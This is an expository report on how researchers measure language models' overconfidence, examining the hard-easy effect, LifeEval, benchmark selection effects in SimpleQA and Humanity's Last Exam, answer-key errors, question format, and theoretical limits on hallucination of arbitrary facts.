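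Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they corrected for these two artefacts. Harvey (1997) objected to this kind of argument, saying that researchers who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain.

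Juslin and colleagues' account still leaves part of the effect in place. Confidence and accuracy are only loosely related across topics and people, so on some topics accuracy is low and confidence is too high, and the same would happen if the experiment were repeated with new questions. Juslin and colleagues regard this as a more genuine effect, though they doubt that it comes from biased thinking. The cause matters little to anyone relying on the answers, because confidence on the hard topics is too high either way.

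The artefacts are also less of a worry with language models, at least for overconfidence on hard sets. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, and with 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, luck typically moves measured accuracy by only about 1.3 points. Luck would typically move it by about five points on the 86 law-school logic questions that Michael and colleagues used, but the seven models that did badly on them were overconfident by far more than that. The ends of the confidence scale are a bigger concern for underconfidence on easy sets, where confidence has much more room to fall below accuracy than to rise above it.

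### LifeEval

A trivia test and a logic test differ in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test that makes one task harder or easier without changing anything else about it. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. For example, an American man has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses how old he will be when he dies.
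3. The model states the probability that its guess is within a given radius of the true age. The radius is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration and compare it with the stated one.

The calculation adds up the chance of death at each age inside the radius. If the person has reached age *a*, the model guesses *g* and the radius is *r*, the true probability is

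$$p=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad S_i=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of surviving from age *a* to age *i*. Because the researchers calculate *p* instead of counting right answers in a sample, luck in the choice of questions cannot create a false hard-easy effect, although the ends of the confidence scale still could.

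With a radius of one year, the models were overconfident by 24.6 points: their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the same task with a radius of 20 years, they were underconfident by 11.5 points, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

The best possible guesses would have had an average true probability of 56.8%, and nearly all the models came close to that. They differed much more in their confidence. The table compares the five models marketed as reasoning models with six chat models. Difficulty is 100% minus the true probability of the best possible guess.

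| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence for every 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The most extreme case was Claude Haiku 3, a chat model whose overconfidence rose by almost exactly ten points for every ten points of difficulty, so it stated about the same confidence however narrow the radius was. The groups are not sharply divided, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model in this study, but its overconfidence rose by only 1.9 points for the same increase in difficulty.

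The reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and may have been in their training text. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the reasoning in every response for figures taken from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Memorised tables can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, showed strong evidence in only one of its 751 responses. In the 692 responses that showed no sign of the tables, its overconfidence rose by 1.8 points for every ten points of difficulty, close to the average for reasoning models.

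Difficulty is also unusually easy to see in LifeEval. The prompt states the radius, and the uncertainty comes from chance events in human life, which more knowledge would not remove. On a trivia question, a model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge, which may not be apparent from the question.

Newer reasoning models have done badly when the uncertainty is of this second kind. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true figure. The ranges contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Longer reasoning widened the ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the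 true figure. Good calibration on LifeEval is therefore not enough to show that a reasoning model knows the limits of its knowledge.

### One confidence rule on two sets

The two LifeEval averages can be used to estimate how much of a gap between recall and reasoning could come from difficulty alone. The following is illustrative arithmetic and not a result from the study. In percentage points, the straight line through the two averages is

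$$\text{confidence}=28.8+0.56\times\text{accuracy}$$

If a model followed this rule on every question set, its confidence would be about 46% on a hard trivia set where it got 30% right, so it would be overconfident by about 16 points. On an easy arithmetic set where it got 95% right, its confidence would be 82%, so it would be underconfident by 13. This difference of about 28 points comes from difficulty, because the rule is the same for recall and reasoning, but a researcher who compared the two sets might conclude that the model has a special problem with recall. The model would be perfectly calibrated on any set, of either kind, where it got about two-thirds of the answers right.

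The size of this false gap depends on the model. At the rates in the LifeEval table, a 65-point difference in accuracy would produce a gap of about 11 points for the average reasoning model and 48 for the average chat model.

Zeng and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 are close to what this rule predicts, even though they look like good evidence of a recall problem. Between competition mathematics and SimpleQA, the model's estimated confidence fell by 0.53 points for each point its accuracy fell, almost the same slope as in the example. A line can be drawn through any two points, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 follows a single rule. It does show that the contrast between the two benchmarks can arise without any difference between recall and reasoning.

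The line does not hold in general, and real models' confidence can change much less with difficulty. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points lower on the law-school logic questions than on science trivia, but its confidence was only six points lower. The reasoning questions were the harder ones in this comparison, so the small drop in confidence made reasoning look like the cause of the overconfidence.

### Models compared with people

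*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human results from Moore and Healy (2008), who found that people overestimate their scores on hard quizzes and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about how well they did, so their estimates fall closer to the middle than their actual scores do.

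Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models were less sensitive to difficulty than people were. Claude 3 Sonnet got 90% of high-school biology questions right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023, which puts its average confidence between 87% and 92%. On expert physics it got 29% right with an ECE of 0.556. If almost all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 84%, at most eight points lower than in high-school biology, although its accuracy was 61 points lower. The comparison with people is indirect because Xu and colleagues could not get the original quiz questions and used others.

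They also tested GPT-4o on two sets of 100 recall questions. On Natural Questions, which collects real search queries, it was right 74% of the time and 77% confident. On SimpleQA, which is much harder, its accuracy fell to 31% but its confidence rose to 87%, so its overconfidence grew from 3 to 56 percentage points.

GPT-4o could evidently tell the two sets apart when the researchers instead showed it ten questions at a time and had it predict, without answering, how many it could get right. It predicted 75% on Natural Questions and 25% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 74% and 36%. But this method can make models underconfident on easy questions. For example, the ECE of Llama-3-70B on college biology rose from 0.014 to 0.171.

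In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same questions. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions by using logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For example, if Haruki Murakami is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, then he is located in Japan.

The paper describes these as reasoning questions, but a model also has to recall the two facts about Murakami and Kyoto before combining them. The results therefore can't show whether overconfidence is worse on reasoning or on recall.

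Sun and colleagues found that all five models they tested were overconfident, by 22 to 59 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was right 35% of the time and OpenAI's o1 73% of the time, but their average confidence was almost the same, at 94% and 95%. Sun and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with confidence among each model's own answers. When GPT-4o was 100% confident, it was right about 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell 2.57 points for each point its confidence fell, so at 90% confidence it was right only about 54% of the time. The drop was 2.77 points for o1 and about 0.5 for people, who were right 81% of the time when they were certain and 54% when they put their chances at 50%.

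These figures show how accuracy varies with confidence, whereas those from LifeEval show how confidence varies with difficulty. They suggest that noise is not the main problem with GPT-4o's and o1's stated confidence. Random error in a well-calibrated judge's reports would make accuracy change by less than one point for each point of confidence, and the figure for people was indeed below one. A figure well above one means that large differences in a model's chances of being right correspond to only small differences in its stated confidence. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of only five points, compared with 20 for people. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did not show this pattern, with a figure of 0.67.

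Sun and colleagues suggest that models cannot tell what is missing from their training text, whereas a person asked about a Roman emperor might realise that they know little Roman history. The experiment did not test this explanation. Models also gave low confidence on unknowable questions, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, which suggests that they can notice at least some gaps in their knowledge.

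### Matching recall and reasoning questions

On the 2,000 questions that people also answered, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and people 66% of the time. GPT-4o was overconfident by 26 points and people by 4. Since their accuracy was about equal, difficulty can't explain much of that difference. A fair comparison of a model's overconfidence on recall and reasoning likewise needs two sets of questions that the model answers with about the same accuracy.

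Researchers have to match the difficulty of recall and reasoning questions separately for each model. Accuracy on the law-school logic questions ranged from 29% for Claude Haiku 3 to 97% for the best models, so no single trivia set could match their difficulty for every model. Labels such as "high school" and "college" don't help either. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o got 96% of college biology questions right but only 72% of high-school physics questions.

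Matching question sets for difficulty can make a model look overconfident if researchers do it by picking questions that the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions with 80% confidence each and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. To match a reasoning test on which the model gets 50%, a researcher keeps the 20 questions it got wrong and 20 of those it got right. Accuracy on the new set is 50% but confidence is still 80%, so the selection alone has produced a 30-point gap.

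It is safer to vary difficulty using something that does not depend on the model's answers, such as the radius in LifeEval. For arithmetic, this could be the number of digits, and for trivia, how rarely a fact appears in print. Researchers could then match the recall and reasoning sets on accuracy in one run and measure overconfidence in another, so that a chance dip in accuracy does not affect both steps. Repeating this at several levels of accuracy would show whether recall produces more overconfidence at every level or only on the hardest questions.

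Two question sets with similar accuracy can still differ in overconfidence if researchers chose the questions differently. Juslin and colleagues reviewed human studies and compared questions that researchers had picked for a test with questions that were representative of their subject. Overconfidence differed between the two kinds of set, and the difference in difficulty did not fully explain it.

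## How the source and format of the questions change the result

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people are more overconfident on questions a researcher has picked than on questions drawn at random. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting attributed the difference to how researchers pick questions. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger may use a cue, such as which one has a team in the top football division. Suppose that cue gives the right answer for 90% of pairs. A person who relies on it and states 90% confidence is well calibrated on random pairs. But test writers like surprising questions, so they tend to choose pairs where the cue fails, which makes the same person look overconfident.

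To test this, the three researchers gave students 50 ordinary general-knowledge questions and questions on all 300 pairs from 25 randomly drawn West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident and got 52.9% right, an overconfidence of about 14 points. On the cities, they were 70.8% confident and got 71.7% right, so they were not overconfident. In 1994, Peter Juslin compared questions that people had picked as good tests of knowledge with questions drawn at random, and also found almost no overconfidence on the random ones.

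The random city pairs were also easier, so the hard-easy effect could account for some of the change. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed that random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. They drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had the higher rate of high-school graduation. People did no better than chance but were about 66% confident. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues also used random questions. They found little overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a lot when people gave a range they were fairly sure contained the answer. How the questions were selected therefore explains much of the human result but not all of it, and the answer format also matters.

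### Keeping the questions a model got wrong

Some tests for language models use adversarial selection, which keeps a question because some model answered it wrongly. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. If a researcher keeps all 200 failures and a random 100 of the successes, accuracy on those 300 questions is 33% and confidence is still 80%, so a model that was perfectly calibrated on the full set looks overconfident by 47 points.

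Varying its confidence from question to question would not protect the model. If it is calibrated at every level of confidence *c*, and the researcher keeps every wrong answer and a share *k* of the right ones, its accuracy at that level becomes

$$\text{accuracy after selection}=\frac{kc}{kc+1-c}$$

With *k* = 1/8, as in the example, the results are:

| Confidence | Accuracy before selection | Accuracy after selection | Apparent overconfidence |
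|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 47 points |
| 60% | 60% | 16% | 44 points |
| 40% | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 17 points |

The effect is weaker when the researcher selects questions based on another model's failures. For example, a second model might also state 80% on all 1,000 questions and get 800 right, including 100 of the 200 that the first model got wrong and 700 of the other 800. On the 300 selected questions it should get about 188 right, or 63%, so it looks overconfident by about 17 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would still get 80% right and look calibrated. The false overconfidence grows with the number of mistakes the models share.

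The effect of this selection also depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. The calculation for the first model assumes that it gives the same answers when the researcher runs the finished test. A model that has learned the wrong winner of an award will probably miss that question again. But if the model had an 80% chance of getting each question right on any attempt, it would correctly answer about 80% of the questions it had missed, and the selection would not bias the result.

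### How SimpleQA selects its questions

OpenAI hired AI trainers to write the questions in SimpleQA. Each trainer saw answers from four OpenAI models and marked them as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a different question, according to Wei and colleagues. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when OpenAI replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a looser rule, in which most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

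The rule requires only one of the four models to give a false answer, so it is milder than keeping only failures. But it also excludes some of the questions on which models would say they don't know. "I don't know" counted as not attempted, so trainers had to discard a question if all four models declined to answer it. This may be part of the difference between SimpleQA and the question about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, where models lacked the fact but stated low confidence.

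A rule that favours questions which invite a wrong answer may also help explain why GPT-4o, in the tests by Xu and colleagues, was more confident on SimpleQA than on the much easier Natural Questions. Difficulty alone would not be expected to raise confidence.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and their confidence in it as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. The larger models were better calibrated, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini and o1-preview ahead of o1-mini. Adversarial selection would push accuracy below confidence even for a calibrated model, so the result can't show how overconfident the models are on factual questions in general. But o1-preview was roughly calibrated on the same questions when judged by how often it repeated an answer, so selection doesn't make every measure look bad.

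Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all the questions right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so they concluded that the test was probably hard for leading models generally. This supports using SimpleQA as a test of knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much the selection of questions adds to overconfidence, because that would require the questions the trainers threw away.

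### Humanity's Last Exam

Reasoning questions can go through the same kind of selection. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe one example, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The test has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, which also includes very specialised recall questions, such as how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

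Before a question could go to human reviewers, several leading models had to fail it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts by question writers passed this screening. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by adding answer options. The organisers acknowledge that this design is partly why scores are low.

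*Humanity's Last Exam* later also removed questions about facts that were easy to look up. According to its leaderboard page at Scale Labs, human auditors reviewed the questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The remaining recall questions are therefore unusual even among questions about hard facts.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, compared four reasoning models on this test and on GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. They measured calibration error as a root mean square, which squares the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Like ECE, this measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but it gives large distances more weight. All figures in the table are percentages.

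| Model | Last Exam: accuracy | Last Exam: confidence | Last Exam: calibration error | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |

o1 was overconfident by 85 points on the exam and by about four on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 88 points lower on the exam, but its confidence was only seven points lower. A switch from reasoning to recall can't explain the difference, because GSM8K is entirely mathematics and mathematics is the largest subject in the exam.

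On the exam, o3 had a much lower error than o4-mini, but Han and colleagues doubt that it was better at recognising its mistakes. They replaced each model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The random numbers gave o3 an error of 36, close to its actual 34, and o4-mini an error of 39, well below its actual 57. o3's own confidence scores were widely spread and not strongly related to accuracy. On GSM8K, this spread made it underconfident by 13 points. Asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced its GSM8K error from 24 to 9, though its responses never included the explanations.

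Newer models have higher accuracy and lower calibration errors. GPT-5 got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50, compared with 2.7% and 89 for GPT-4o. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the ten most accurate models got between 36% and 55% right. Nine of them have published calibration errors, which range from 20 to 57.

Some of this improvement may come from accuracy alone. The most accurate model got 54.8% right and had an error of 39. At that accuracy, o1's average confidence of 93% would have made it overconfident by 38 points. The second model got 46.5% right with an error of 20, so its average confidence can't have been much above 67%. Its training had evidently led it to state lower confidence on these questions.

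The choice of test can therefore determine whether models look more overconfident on recall or on reasoning. Comparing SimpleQA, a selected set of recall questions, with GSM8K, an unselected set of mathematics questions, makes recall look worse. Comparing TriviaQA, an unselected set of trivia questions, with Humanity's Last Exam, a selected test with a large share of mathematics, would probably make reasoning look worse.

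### A limit on the share of right answers

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* used nine datasets, three each for recall, logic and mathematics. It limited both right and wrong answers to at most 65% of each dataset, because the study trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right, and these classifiers need enough examples of both outcomes.

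The appendix doesn't explain how the study met the limit. It describes drawing 1,800 examples at random from each dataset, but random sampling would not bring a model's accuracy down to 65% on problems that it nearly always solves. SVAMP, one of the mathematics sets, also has only 1,000 problems, too few to supply 1,800 different ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 1,800 as the total for each of the three subjects.

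The most obvious way to meet the limit is to discard surplus questions that the tested model answers correctly, but this would be adversarial selection based on that model's own failures. If a model answers 1,800 easy problems with 94% confidence and gets 94% right, it has 1,692 right answers and 108 wrong ones. To bring accuracy down to 65%, the researcher can keep only 200 of the right answers. The model then looks overconfident by 29 points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

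On hard recall questions the limit would have the opposite effect. If a model gets only 25% right, the researcher has to discard wrong answers until accuracy reaches 35%, which reduces any overconfidence by ten points. Together the two adjustments would shift the comparison by 39 points in favour of recall. They would also make accuracy on the two sets more similar, as a fair comparison needs, but by selecting questions based on whether the model answered them correctly.

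The results for open models are consistent with the inference that the study discarded right answers. Qwen3-32B had an ECE of 0.27 on mathematics after answering. The smaller Qwen3-8B got 94% of GSM8K right in tests by Yang, Wu and colleagues. If Qwen3-32B had been about as accurate across the mathematics sets, it could have been overconfident by only about six points, so an ECE of 0.27 would have required strong underconfidence. At 65% accuracy, an average confidence of 92% would produce the same error. This evidence is only suggestive because the mathematics sets include competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K.

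Averaged over the five open models, ECE was 0.27 on recall, 0.29 on mathematics and 0.35 on logic. While the sampling remains unclear, these figures aren't evidence that the models are best calibrated on recall. AUROC is safer because it measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which discarding right answers at random doesn't change on average. It averaged 0.66 on recall, 0.62 on mathematics and 0.59 on logic. The models were slightly better at ranking their answers on recall, the opposite of what Zeng and colleagues found when they compared SimpleQA with competition mathematics. SimpleQA's selection rule may have contributed to that earlier result by removing well-known facts, which models could have ranked highest.

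The nine-dataset study's figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 add little new evidence. Of its 24 calibration and AUROC figures for these models, 22 match those in Kale's other paper when rounded to two decimals, even though the two papers describe different datasets. Readers should therefore not treat the results as independent. One of the two exceptions is Claude's post-answer ECE on logic, which is 0.27 in the nine-dataset study and 0.472 in the other paper. The higher figure was the strongest sign that Claude was worse calibrated on reasoning than on trivia, and it now looks less reliable.

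### Local news and old trivia

Recall questions can produce large calibration errors without adversarial selection. Kale used 201 Marathi questions drawn from local news reports, and the question writers didn't have to find ones that a model got wrong. The questions include where in the city of Nashik a national environmental court halted tree-felling in 2022 and which city a regional party leader was touring in 2023.

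Before answering, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.421 on these questions, compared with 0.205 on trivia translated into Marathi. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECEs were 0.378 and 0.122. Their confidence was also a poor predictor of which answers would be right, with AUROCs of 0.521 and 0.558. After answering, both models' ECEs fell by more than 0.12. Seeing its answer had made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 on the English trivia, so attempting a question may be more informative when the fact is obscure.

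Kale doesn't give accuracy for the local questions either, so it's uncertain whether the error reflects overconfidence or underconfidence. Overconfidence seems more likely, but a model could also have a high ECE if it gave very low confidence on questions about Nashik and then got more of them right than its confidence implied. The grading also differed. Marathi speakers scored the local answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit, while the trivia answers had to match a reference in English or Marathi.

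TriviaQA may understate overconfidence, because it has been public since 2017 and its questions and answers may be in models' training data. Suppose a model has memorised 300 of 1,000 questions and answers them all correctly with 95% confidence. On the other 700, its confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. Over the whole set, its average confidence is 84.5% and its accuracy is 65%, which reduces the measured overconfidence to 19.5 points.

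Newly written questions can show how much memorisation affects the result. For mathematics, Han and colleagues also looked at GSM1k, which imitates GSM8K with new problems, and found similar trends. Kale compared TriviaQA with mathematics and logic collections published only in 2025, and did not include a similar check for trivia. The models had less opportunity to memorise the newer collections, which could make recall look better calibrated than it is.

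### Wrong reference answers

A model can also look overconfident because the answer key is wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined the 56 answers that an automatic grader marked as incorrect. In 28 cases, the question was flawed. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, and reputable websites give different dates for when Richard Nixon left the naval reserve. Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%.

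In 2025, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. They had found incorrect answers, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original set. For the new one, they also checked conflicting sources against each other.

Adversarial selection raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose ten of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and a model gets 80% of the other 990 right. It is marked wrong on 198 sound questions and all ten faulty ones. A test made only of these 208 questions is nearly 5% faulty, up from 1% in the draft. SimpleQA's second trainer, who answered every question independently, should have caught many wrong reference answers.

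A 3% error rate in the answer key or grading can add about three points to measured overconfidence. That is small compared with the 56 points Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but on easy tests such errors can account for all of the measured overconfidence. Both o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence on GSM8K and got about 96% right, and Han and colleagues attribute at least some of the gap to these errors. If the errors explain the whole gap, the two models were not overconfident on GSM8K.

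### Multiple choice and short answers

Question format can change a model's measured overconfidence even when its knowledge and stated confidence stay the same, because a model that doesn't know a fact can still guess the right answer when given options. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts, guesses the rest, and states 80% confidence every time. If it has to write short answers and all its guesses are wrong, it gets 60% right and is overconfident by 20 points. With four options per question, it guesses another ten correctly and is overconfident by ten points. On true-or-false questions, it guesses another 20 correctly and is perfectly calibrated.

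Lucky guesses are rarely correct on SimpleQA. About a third of its answers are dates, and a question may ask for the day, month and year when an album received a sales award. A model that recalls only the year gets no credit on such a question.

A real model's confidence may change with the format. On the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench, models often stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options. Listing the options can also help a model recognise the right answer, while plausible wrong options can make it confident in a mistake. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found overconfidence on multiple-choice questions and slight underconfidence on short-answer questions. Guessing alone would produce the opposite pattern. But the multiple-choice questions came from a test of academic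 subjects and the short-answer questions from TriviaQA, so the difference may come from the content rather than the format.

Differences in question format also confuse comparisons between recall and reasoning. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, a model had a 50% chance of guessing a BoolQ trivia question correctly but a 20% chance on a law-school logic question with five options, so guessing raised accuracy less on the logic questions. In the nine-dataset study, all the recall questions required a written answer, while two of the three logic sets were yes-or-no or multiple-choice.

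Grading also affects the result. The nine-dataset study marked a factual answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer, ignoring minor differences in form, so a correct answer in an unexpected wording would count as a confident error. This is much less likely with multiple-choice answers. SimpleQA avoids most of the problem by using a language model as the grader. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the grader's decisions and disagreed with two.

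Researchers can separate the effect of format from that of content by asking both recall and reasoning questions in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Christopher Ackerman did this in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) by turning SimpleQA into multiple choice and GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, into short answers. He studied whether models chose to answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so his experiment doesn't measure overconfidence in percentage points, but the same design would work with stated confidence. Changing the format also changes the difficulty, since a model that knows only the year of an award might pick out the full date from a list of options. Researchers would therefore have to match accuracy on recall and reasoning questions again within each format before comparing the two.

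## Why rare facts stay unlearned while rules can be learned

Question selection, answer format and faulty answer keys can all exaggerate overconfidence, but a language model would still get facts wrong on a perfectly fair test. One reason is that some facts are arbitrary, meaning that no other fact implies them. A person's birthday is arbitrary, so reading a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model give it correctly. The sum of 4,787 and 2,968 is a systematic fact, because the rules of addition determine it. A model can learn those rules from other sums and then get this one right, even if it never appeared in the training text.

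OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the difference with pet photos. Given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to label new ones reliably. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced algorithm would make errors on new photos, because nothing in a photo depends on the pet's birthday.

Many facts are only partly arbitrary. What a person had for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but a model could learn to predict the lunches of someone who always eats the same thing. It might also guess from a scientist's Japanese name that they were born in Japan, but it couldn't tell the town from the name.

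### A minimum rate of false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well must make up some arbitrary facts. The rate at which it does so is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This report calls such facts singletons.

In this result, "calibrated" describes how often a model writes a statement, not how sure it is that an answer is right. If statements are grouped by the probability that the model would write them, the model is calibrated when each group makes up the same share of its output as it does of real text. This is a weak requirement. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that even a model that gives every statement the same probability can meet it.

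The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the facts in any new text were not in the training text. Suppose they make up 20% of the facts that people write down.
2. A calibrated model's output has to match real text in this respect, so at least about 20% of the statements it writes must also be ones it has never seen.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false.

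In the formula, *n* is the number of training documents, *S* is the number of singletons, and *F* and *H* are the numbers of possible true and false arbitrary statements. With probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\text{false-statement rate}\;\ge\;\frac{S}{n}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{F}{H}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

The last two terms are usually small. At 99% certainty, the final one is about 0.006 for a million documents. The other is 300 times *F*/*H*, which is negligible for a topic like lunches, where possible false reports vastly outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about lunch described a meal that no other post mentioned, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunch would be false.

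The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Each document is an independent draw from a source that doesn't change, and contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- Everything in the training text is true.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version of the result lets some be more likely than average, up to a fixed factor.
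- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

The result holds even with perfect training data, so errors don't have to come from false claims in the text. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real text could lower the minimum error rate, for example because documents contain several related facts.

They also show that the minimum can't be much higher. Their proof describes a simple program that memorises every fact in the training text and divides the singletons' share of its output equally among all unseen statements. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements is no higher than the share of singletons.

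Kalai and Vempala's result does not cover two kinds of fact. The first is systematic facts, such as the inequality 17 < 252,395, which a model has no statistical reason to get wrong. The second is any type of fact that tends to appear more than once. Most published articles, for example, are listed in several indexes and on their authors' web pages. The result therefore does not explain made-up references, which are among the best-known errors of language models. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every title. The same probably applies to many test questions. An award winner's name is likely to be on several web pages, so a model that gets it wrong may have read it and failed to retain it.

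### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a corpus, so the result relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item from a source has not appeared before. The estimate is the share of items so far that appeared exactly once.

We can see why this works by removing one item from the corpus and checking whether it also appears in the rest. If it doesn't, it was a singleton. Repeating this for every item gives the share of items that would have been new to the rest of the corpus, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of items.

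The same result follows from probabilities. Let *p<sub>y</sub>* be the chance that any one mention concerns fact *y*. The chance that *y* has not come up in *N* mentions is (1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the expected missing mass is the left-hand side below. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact identity:

$$\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^N=\frac{\text{expected number of singletons in } N+1 \text{ mentions}}{N+1}$$

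Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times. It mentions 200 people's birthdays only once, and the other 800 mentions concern 100 famous people, an average of eight each. The estimated missing mass is 200/1,000, or 20%. If the same source produced another 1,000 mentions, about 200 of them would concern people whose birthdays were not in the corpus.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. Of the 300 people in the corpus, 200 appear only once, and they account for a fifth of the mentions. These singletons indicate how many other birthdays the corpus missed. The estimate doesn't imply that the model will get those 200 birthdays wrong, since it might memorise them all.

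With so few mentions, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that it falls within 16 percentage points of the true missing mass 95% of the time. With a million mentions, the margin is about half a percentage point. But larger corpora don't necessarily have a smaller share of singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the data grows, and that developers remove duplicates from training text.

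### One exact date from a spread of 365

If someone asks the model for the birthday of a person who was not in the corpus, the best it can do, ignoring leap years, is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. But if it answers with a date, it has to print a specific one, such as 7 March, which looks as definite as a birthday that appeared hundreds of times in the corpus. A calibrated model would write "I don't know" only about as often as it appears in real text.

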